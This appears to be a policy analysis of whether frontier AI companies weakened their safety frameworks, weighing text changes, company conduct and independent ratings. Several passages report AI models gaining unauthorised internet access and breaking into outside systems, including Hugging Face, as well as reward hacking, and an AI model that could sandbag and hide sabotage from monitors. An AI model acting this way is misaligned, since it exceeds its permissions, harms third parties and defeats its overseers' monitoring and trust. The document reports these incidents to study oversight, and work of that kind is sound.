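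A legal minimum would reduce the temptation to promise less, because doing so wouldn't let a company escape liability for falling below the minimum. Companies could also make their voluntary promises easier to enforce. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would burden the company much, and a court could check both without judging how dangerous a model is, which it would have to do to enforce a promise to keep risk acceptable.

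## What did the companies do when their own rules applied?

Conduct matters as well as wording, because a company can follow a weak rule or ignore a strict one. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly slowed their work, restricted a model or kept one off the market. Sometimes a safety framework required it, but more often the company had just had a security incident or its executives thought caution was wise.

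These cases are different kinds of evidence about legalistic hollowing, the charge that a later text leaves a company free where an earlier one would have bound it. A company that is free to continue can still choose to stop. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, describes pacing as labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Pacing by choice may have the same immediate effect as required pacing, but it doesn't bind the same executives, or their successors, the next time.

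| Decision | Did the text in force require it? | Would an earlier version have required more? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, protection against more insiders |
| OpenAI reportedly disbands its Preparedness team, July 2026 | No, but it didn't forbid it | Yes, the 2023 version gave the team duties |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer 2026 | Apparently not | Apparently not |
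| Anthropic pauses some tests and training, summer 2026 | No | No |
| Anthropic finds its AI research threshold unmet, August 2026 | It required an assessment | Possibly, because doubt used to count as a crossing |
| OpenAI releases Astra with extra safeguards, September 2026 | Yes, it required the safeguards | Yes, a medium score after safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, September 2026 | Apparently not | Apparently not |
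| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Apparently not | Probably, security against theft by states |

### Anthropic's first use of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Its policy required them because the company could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help to people making weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. The rule worked much as Anthropic had designed it. The company had prepared the safeguards in advance, so it could activate them and release the model on the same day.

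Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of the policy had excluded more insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether its controls would have met the previous wording. If they would have met it, the change made no practical difference that month. Otherwise, version 2.1 would have required Anthropic to put at least a substitute protection in place first.

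### Was Anthropic's research moving twice as fast?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was harder to apply. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

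METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year's work brings progress that would previously have taken eleven days less than two years. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In September Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work. This doesn't contradict the August finding, because leading part of the work is different from doubling the overall pace. Suppose Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The whole job would take 74 per cent as long as before:

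1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast

AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the real acceleration could be much greater. The 26 per cent figure doesn't show whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

METR's broader, 11-week investigation came closer. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

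Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. But he argued, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Five days later, the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

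The August finding was defensible as a best estimate. But version 2.1 required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed if it couldn't rule out a crossing, and calling a crossing "plausible" doesn't rule it out. Version 2.1 measured progress against a different period, so applying it might still have led to a different answer. Anthropic had also raised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date of the August report's model assessment.

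The wording mattered less by then. Meeting the threshold in August would have raised the question of compulsory outside review, but it wouldn't have stopped any training, as it might have under version 2.1.

### Anthropic's pauses in training

Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during cyber tests because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July 2026. It then stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

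Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) doesn't cite any clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring these pauses. Neither version 3.4 nor version 2.1 has a threshold for cyberattacks, and the pause in version 2.1 depended on protecting models from theft. Dropping the pause commitment in February therefore did not affect these pauses.

A stricter threshold might not have helped either, because a rule that depends on test results can't stop a danger that the tests miss. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added a deliberately misconfigured test with no legitimate solution, to see whether a model will go outside its permitted targets.

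Some of Anthropic's restraint came before the incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was earning rewards without properly completing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

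Anthropic lost time and probably revenue because of these decisions. They are fairly good evidence that it sometimes acts without an incident forcing it to, although most of the details come from the company. Anthropic also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

### OpenAI releases a Critical model

Immediately after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements.

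OpenAI took further measures after early signs that Astra had Critical cyber capability. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it paused any of its work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, after strengthening the safety and security of the training environment.

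The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, but OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. It could argue that this requirement didn't yet apply, because it confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, when it judged the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI can therefore easily avoid the halt by confirming a rating slowly. In this case it acted on its doubts 25 days before resolving them, so it did more than a narrow reading of the rule required.

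OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially restricted its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the extra checks, which also affected ordinary customers, might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

In tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2023 release rule would have required the safeguards, including the limits on access, to lower Astra's score by two levels, from critical to medium. The refusal rate doesn't show whether Astra would have passed, because it doesn't measure how much help a successful attacker received.

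OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors examine for signs of misconduct. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and sometimes concealed sabotage. The framework sets no threshold for either ability, so OpenAI could weigh these results in its overall judgement, but no rule made them a reason to delay the release.

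OpenAI did have evidence that Astra was less inclined to misbehave. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face hack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. A low tendency to misbehave matters more when monitoring is less reliable, but monitoring is also meant to protect people if those tests are wrong.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reports. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает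 ИИ-модель*.

The framework doesn't prescribe a pause after an incident, so OpenAI appears to have chosen this one. The quick alert also suggests that its earlier changes had helped. When OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on records of the July hack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI gave up more by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September over safety concerns its researchers raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needed "more time to meet our safety standards."

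OpenAI doesn't appear to have identified the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. If its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards didn't "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership agreed, the framework required the delay. If managers applied a stricter internal standard, the delay was voluntary. The decision is strong evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that the framework constrains the company, because the rule is too vague for outsiders to tell whether it required the delay.

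### What happened to the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes this. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists forming a dedicated team among the main features of the 2023 framework. OpenAI could not have disbanded the team under that version without amending it or leaving the team's duties undone.

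OpenAI had removed the team's named duties in April 2025, so the reported change in 2026 didn't require another amendment. If the report is correct, an edit that seemed administrative made a later change easier, and also less visible, since OpenAI had no revised text to publish.

OpenAI continued its evaluation work. In September it described a "preparedness evaluation" of Astra that combined benchmarks with expert assessments. But several people with relevant experience had left by mid-August. Axios names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Their departures make it more important to know who is now responsible for the evaluations, though they don't establish that the evaluations became worse.

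### Late disclosures at xAI and Google

xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework by about three months, and it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, while it still had only a draft. The text it published that August couldn't govern a release that had already happened.

KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems during cyber testing in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had handled a similar problem more openly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic searched records of 141,000 past test runs and announced the three intrusions it found.

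### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), restates the three steps he proposed:

1. Companies would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
2. Industry and democratic governments would work together to control the pace of AI.
3. The United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

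The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Amodei wanted to slow development but called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Embedding evaluators was the first step, and the easiest for a company to take alone. Anthropic committed to it and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November don't provide employee-level access.

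Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish its findings, and OpenAI can redact confidential information but can't remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is more access than the Preparedness Framework requires, but Mowshowitz is right that it falls short of what Altman promised in September.

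Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

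Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for it. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports, although other news may have contributed.

Amodei presented the delay as a decision to adopt a higher standard, and version 3.4 doesn't appear to have required the delay. If Anthropic had met the old research threshold, version 2.1 probably would have required a delay until the company had security against theft by states. Anthropic will extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it decides how much progress is enough.

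## Do innocent explanations fit the changes better than hollowing does?

In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and nine months later it delayed its own next model. It would have had little reason to delay if it had dropped the commitment only to escape it, so a wish for freedom can't fully explain the change. The companies and their defenders offer five innocent explanations for the revisions: they learned from experience, they stopped overstating their promises, rivals made acting alone pointless, investors and the law required the change, and statutes replaced the voluntary commitments.

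Some innocent explanations are compatible with the charge of legalistic hollowing, which requires a lost constraint but not a bad motive. The charge fails if the company has learned from experience and the new rule protects people at least as well as the old one, if the company is being candid that the old rule never had any force, or if a law now imposes the same constraint. But a company that cites competition or its investors is usually admitting that it gave up a constraint and arguing that it had good reason to. That argument could be entirely true even if the change hollowed out the rule.

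### The companies' case

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of its policy, makes the fullest case for learning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The policy's designers had expected models to clearly cross a risk threshold, after which developers could warn governments with strong evidence. But Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, it still couldn't show that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

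Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when its targets were hard but reachable. The pressure to meet ASL-3 led researchers to prioritise classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) and got busy departments to cooperate. But he saw no way to protect models against foreign states within about two years, except by pausing or by slowing the company almost as much as a pause would.

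The case for candour is that a false promise harms those who rely on it. People choose jobs and governments set priorities on the assumption that a company will stop when it said it would. If its leaders know they won't stop, admitting it gives everyone else time to adjust. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitment was irrevocable, and GovAI already thought a pause unlikely.

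Competition matters because if one developer paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat such a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

OpenAI's explanation relies mostly on its need for investors and its negotiations with two attorneys general. Even the campaigners at Not For Private Gain recognised that the nonprofit's claim on AGI might be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

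Finally, laws can make a voluntary rule redundant. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separate documents already cover some legal requirements. If a regulator can enforce a duty, the public may lose nothing when a company removes its own weaker version.

### What each explanation predicts

Hollowing is a plausible alternative to these explanations only if the company has a motive for it. A company might want more freedom while keeping the reputation it gained from its rules.

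| Explanation | Direction | Timing | Who gains discretion | What replaces the old rule | What outsiders hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Both ways, following the evidence | After tests or incidents | Whoever can best judge the evidence, including outsiders | A better test | The evidence for the change |
| Candour | Looser text, unchanged conduct | Once the company knows it won't keep the promise | Nobody new | A smaller promise that the company keeps | An admission that it overstated the old one |
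| Competition | Looser only where restraint would cost ground | When rivals draw close | Executives, until rivals accept the same rule | A way back to the stricter rule | The change and the conditions for reversing it |
| Capital and law | Looser on returns and control, not on testing | At funding rounds and regulators' deadlines | Investors and regulators | Terms that someone can enforce | Legal filings |
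| Statutes | Looser only where a law covers the same ground | Once the law is in force | Regulators | A legal duty at least as strict | Which law took over |
| Hollowing | Looser wherever a rule would hurt | Shortly before the rule would apply | Executives | The company's own judgement | The surviving name, but not the loss |

The timing of a change does little to distinguish learning from hollowing. A company is most likely to find a flaw in a rule when it prepares to apply it, so both explanations predict a rewrite shortly before the rule would bind. The direction of a single change doesn't help much either, since every explanation allows some loosening.

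What replaced the old commitment and how openly the company announced the change are better tests. A company that has learned something can usually offer a better way of checking, and if it is being candid, it has no reason to make the change hard to notice.

### Thirteen changes compared

| Change | Direction | Timing | Who gains discretion | Checkable replacement? | Outsiders told? | Best fit | Main weakness |
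|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: argued case replaces fixed tests, October 2024 | Mixed | Seven months before ASL-3 | Executives | Partly | Yes | Learning | Outsiders can check a pass mark more easily |
| Anthropic: wider competitor exception, October 2024 | Looser | No known rival had triggered it | Executives | No | Not in the changelog | Competition | An honest exception needs no hiding |
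| Google: hold on development becomes optional, February 2025 | Looser | As the rule was due to start | Google | No | Only in the new text | Competition | Google left it off its list of changes |
| OpenAI: persuasion removed, April 2025 | Looser | Unclear | OpenAI | No | Yes | Learning | Google soon added a similar risk |
| OpenAI: judgement replaces the second score, April 2025 | Mixed | About two months before it was likely to matter | Executives | Partly | Yes | Learning | OpenAI set no clear standard |
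| OpenAI: fewer guaranteed tests of fine-tuned models, April 2025 | Looser | The same | OpenAI | Partly | As "more detail" | Hollowing | Many customers can't retrain the models anyway |
| Anthropic: more insiders excluded, May 2025 | Looser | Eight days before ASL-3 | Executives | No | Yes | Hollowing | Anthropic published its reasons |
| Google: manipulation added, September 2025 | Tighter | Two months after the EU's code | Nobody | Yes, a threshold | Yes | Learning | The EU's code covered the same risk |
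| OpenAI: profit caps removed, October 2025 | Looser | As the caps began to matter | Investors | Yes, a 26 per cent stake | Yes | Capital and law | The public loses if profits are enormous |
| OpenAI: nonprofit's control narrowed, October 2025 | Looser outside safety | Under pressure from investors' terms | The PBC's board | Partly, terms that states can enforce | Yes | Capital and law | Investors complained mainly about caps and equity |
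| Anthropic: pause commitment dropped, February 2026 | Looser | Nine months before it met its research threshold | Executives | Partly, Risk Reports | Yes | Competition | The argument is weak against short pauses |
| Anthropic: trust can demand outside review, April 2026 | Tighter | Two months after the rewrite | The trust | Yes | Yes | Learning | A review can't stop a release |
| Anthropic: founders can block one of the trust's directors, November 2026 | Looser | At the listing | The founders | No | Yes, in the prospectus | Hollowing | The trust is now safer from investors |

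Learning fits five changes best, competition and hollowing three each, and capital and law two. The changes differ greatly in importance and several verdicts are close, so these counts aren't a score.

Learning best explains the changes where a company could point to a particular flaw, such as OpenAI's misleading second score. It explains the changes to promises to pause much less well. Companies that follow the evidence should sometimes find that a rule is too weak, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI made its halt for Critical models stricter in one respect, but none of the four companies clearly strengthened its commitment overall.

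The competition explanation predicts that a company will do part of what it recommends alone and ask others to join it in the rest. Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 fits this well. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter of that.

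A company citing competition should also say when it would restore the stricter rule. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for slowing or pausing under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute points out that they wanted other companies and countries to stop at the same time, but hadn't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until they do, the public can't tell whether they are promising to pause under certain conditions or putting it off indefinitely.

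OpenAI's need for capital explains why it had to offer investors more, but not how much the nonprofit had to give up. Not For Private Gain says that in January 2025 the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive about $30 billion, or roughly 9 to 19 per cent of the company. It ended up with 26 per cent, and investors still accepted the deal. The final terms therefore depended partly on bargaining, as well as on the need for capital.

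Laws are the weakest explanation for what the companies removed. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable alternative. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect the following month, but neither they nor SB 53 restored Anthropic's promise to pause. Laws do help explain what companies added. GovAI notes that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly what California and the EU's code expect from companies anyway, so the reports may be a smaller voluntary concession than they appear.

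### Where several explanations fit equally well

The published texts reveal little about why the developers made three of the changes. Anthropic may have dropped its pause commitment because of what it had learned, because it wanted to be candid, or because of competition. The timing of OpenAI's decision to replace its second score fits both learning and hollowing. Google may have added manipulation to the risks it covers because of its own research or because of the EU's code.

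Evidence about the people involved can sometimes help test an innocent explanation. Anthropic dropped its commitment two weeks after publishing difficult test results for Claude Opus 4.6, and the timing looked suspicious. But Karnofsky reports that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so those results can't have prompted him to start. That makes the timing look more innocent. His account also means that Anthropic renewed its "public commitment" in May 2025 while he, a senior adviser on the policy, wanted to abandon it. To be fully candid, Anthropic would have had to mention that disagreement at the time.

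A company's conduct is also evidence, because one that honestly thinks a rule is unwise and loosens it should still act cautiously. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei called the delays "costly". The company had also kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its Mythos and Fable lines. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

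Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances he thinks would justify a unilateral pause, and he may publish a version of it. If Anthropic adopted such conditions, even loosely, that would support the view that it revised its commitments because of what it had learned, and not simply because it wanted more freedom. If one of those conditions were met and Anthropic then removed it, that would be strong evidence against that view.

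### What independent ratings measure

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies plan to manage risk. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI examined frameworks against 65 criteria. SaferAI gave 0 per cent where a framework didn't mention a principle and 100 per cent where the company had implemented measures in an exemplary way.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. For the 2026 edition of its index, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the five companies discussed here. The earlier overall grades come from the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

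| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Overall index grade, December 2025 | Overall index grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 22% | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 18% | D | F | D |

SaferAI scored Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. The learning explanation predicts that later versions will be better, so these scores count against it. SaferAI had criticised Anthropic's October 2024 revision for replacing precise definitions with qualitative descriptions. But a rating that rewards precision will also penalise a company for admitting that its precise threshold was arbitrary. Part of the fall may also come from a change in method, unless SaferAI used the same criteria both times.

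A later SaferAI study found scores ranging from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. It also found that a company could reach 51 per cent by adopting every leading practice already used by at least one peer. This weakens the competition explanation, because a company can hardly blame competition for its lack of a measure that a rival has already adopted. It could still object that adopting all of them together would cost too much.

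The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the changes to pause commitments a "moving goalpost" and thought they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ after dropping its own commitment. Perhaps its new reports made up for the loss, or perhaps one promise has little effect on an average of 37 indicators. The overall grade doesn't show which explanation is right.

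Some of the index's indicators measure things other than a company's safeguards, such as whether it took part in the institute's own survey or endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The 2026 edition also added indicators for incidents and military use, so its overall grades aren't strictly comparable with previous ones.

Compliance is harder to measure. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge (LCFI) compared companies' published policies with the UK government's list of best practices, and gave Anthropic 82 per cent and Amazon 58 per cent. Anthropic did particularly well on scaling because it was the only company that had published a policy on it. Rewarding this was reasonable at the time, but checking whether a document exists can't detect hollowing, because a hollowed-out policy is still a published document.

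The same problem affects the promise companies made at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting one, which suggests that many kept the promise. But the evidence on whether companies obey their frameworks comes from individual cases, such as Anthropic's list of its own lapses and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. None of these ratings tracks both the same promise through several revisions and the company's conduct at each stage.

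### How much should several loosenings change a reader's mind?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is deliberately shedding its constraints and an 80 per cent chance that it revises its rules for innocent reasons, which gives odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a company shedding constraints has an 80 per cent chance of loosening any given rule, while an innocent company has a 35 per cent chance of doing so.

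One loosening is therefore about 2.3 times as likely from a company that is shedding constraints:

0.80 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.3

The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2.3 to 4, which is a probability of about 36 per cent. If five loosenings were independent of one another, they would multiply the original odds by much more:

(0.80 ÷ 0.35)⁵ ≈ 62

The odds would be 62 to 4, or about 94 per cent.

Now suppose the loosenings can have a common cause. There is a 25 per cent chance that competition becomes fierce, and an innocent company then loosens each rule with a probability of 80 per cent. Otherwise it does so with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance that it loosens any one rule hasn't changed:

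0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35

But the chance that it loosens all five is now much higher than before:

0.25 × 0.80⁵ + 0.75 × 0.20⁵ ≈ 0.082

A company shedding constraints would loosen all five with probability 0.80⁵, or about 0.328. That is only four times the probability under an innocent explanation, so the odds that the company is shedding constraints rise from 1:4 to 1:1.

| Loosenings observed | Probability of deliberate shedding if they are independent | Probability if they can share a cause |
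|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| One | 36% | 36% |
| Two | 57% | 46% |
| Five | 94% | 50% |

In the shared-cause example, even a hundred loosenings couldn't raise the probability of deliberate shedding above 50 per cent. Fierce competition had a one-in-four chance of affecting every rule, so a longer list can't raise the odds of deliberate shedding over the innocent explanation more than fourfold.

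Many of the real changes share causes, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the evidence. OpenAI made its April 2025 changes in a single rewrite, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their pause rules while competing with one another and reading one another's frameworks. A change to a testing rule and a change to who elects directors are less likely to share a cause, so finding both should count as stronger evidence than finding two changes to testing.

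How a company describes a loosening can matter more than how many loosenings it makes. Suppose a company shedding constraints is five times as likely as an innocent one to weaken a rule and present the change as a clarification. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the company was shedding constraints would move to 5 to 4, or 56 per cent, after a single case. Five openly announced loosenings could not move the reader as far if they might share a cause. If a costly tightening is half as likely from a company shedding constraints as from an innocent one, it halves the odds.

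### Who keeps the list?

Readers rarely see all the changes. Suppose a revision loosens ten rules and tightens ten others. A critic lists eight of the loosenings and two of the tightenings, and the company lists two of the loosenings and eight of the tightenings. Every item on both lists is accurate, but the critic's readers think 80 per cent of the changes were loosenings, while the company's readers think 20 per cent were.

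Both news coverage and company announcements can be selective about changes. Axios's report on Future of Life Institute's 2026 index focused on a retreat from safety pledges, which was one of the index's main findings. In the index, the institute also credited Google with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Anthropic with committing to outside audits. Anthropic introduced its October 2024 revision as a set of "key improvements" but left its wider competitor exception out of the changelog.

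Rules that stay the same get even less attention. Anthropic still promises to investigate anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, to protect the staff who make them, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress safety concerns. A company trying to escape every constraint would have reason to remove these promises too.

The thirteen changes compared above were also chosen because they are important or disputed, so the share that loosen rules doesn't show how often companies loosen their rules in general. A fairer method would be to choose dangerous situations first, without looking at anyone's list of changes, and then apply every version of the rules to each one. That would also catch losses that neither the company nor its critics had noticed.

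### How harmless steps add up

A theatre with two fire exits can close either one for repairs while the other stays open. One manager might close the left exit because the right one is enough. Years later, another might close the right exit because there hasn't been a fire in a long time. Each decision might sound sensible at a meeting, but together they leave the theatre with no fire exit.

Safety rules can fail when a company justifies one change by pointing to a safeguard it later weakens. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and intended its Risk Reports to help make up for it. In July, it let fewer staff see the full reports and raised the research threshold that could make outside review compulsory. It had plausible reasons for the July changes, and it had strengthened outside review in April. But anyone who accepted the February change because of the reports and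 reviews would need to reconsider it after July.

Even if every change has an innocent explanation, the series as a whole may not have been harmless. Judging that also requires comparing the latest version with the first, which the companies' procedures don't require. Anthropic must record how each new version of its policy differs "from the prior draft", so its board could approve each accurate list of changes without ever comparing the 2023 and 2026 versions.
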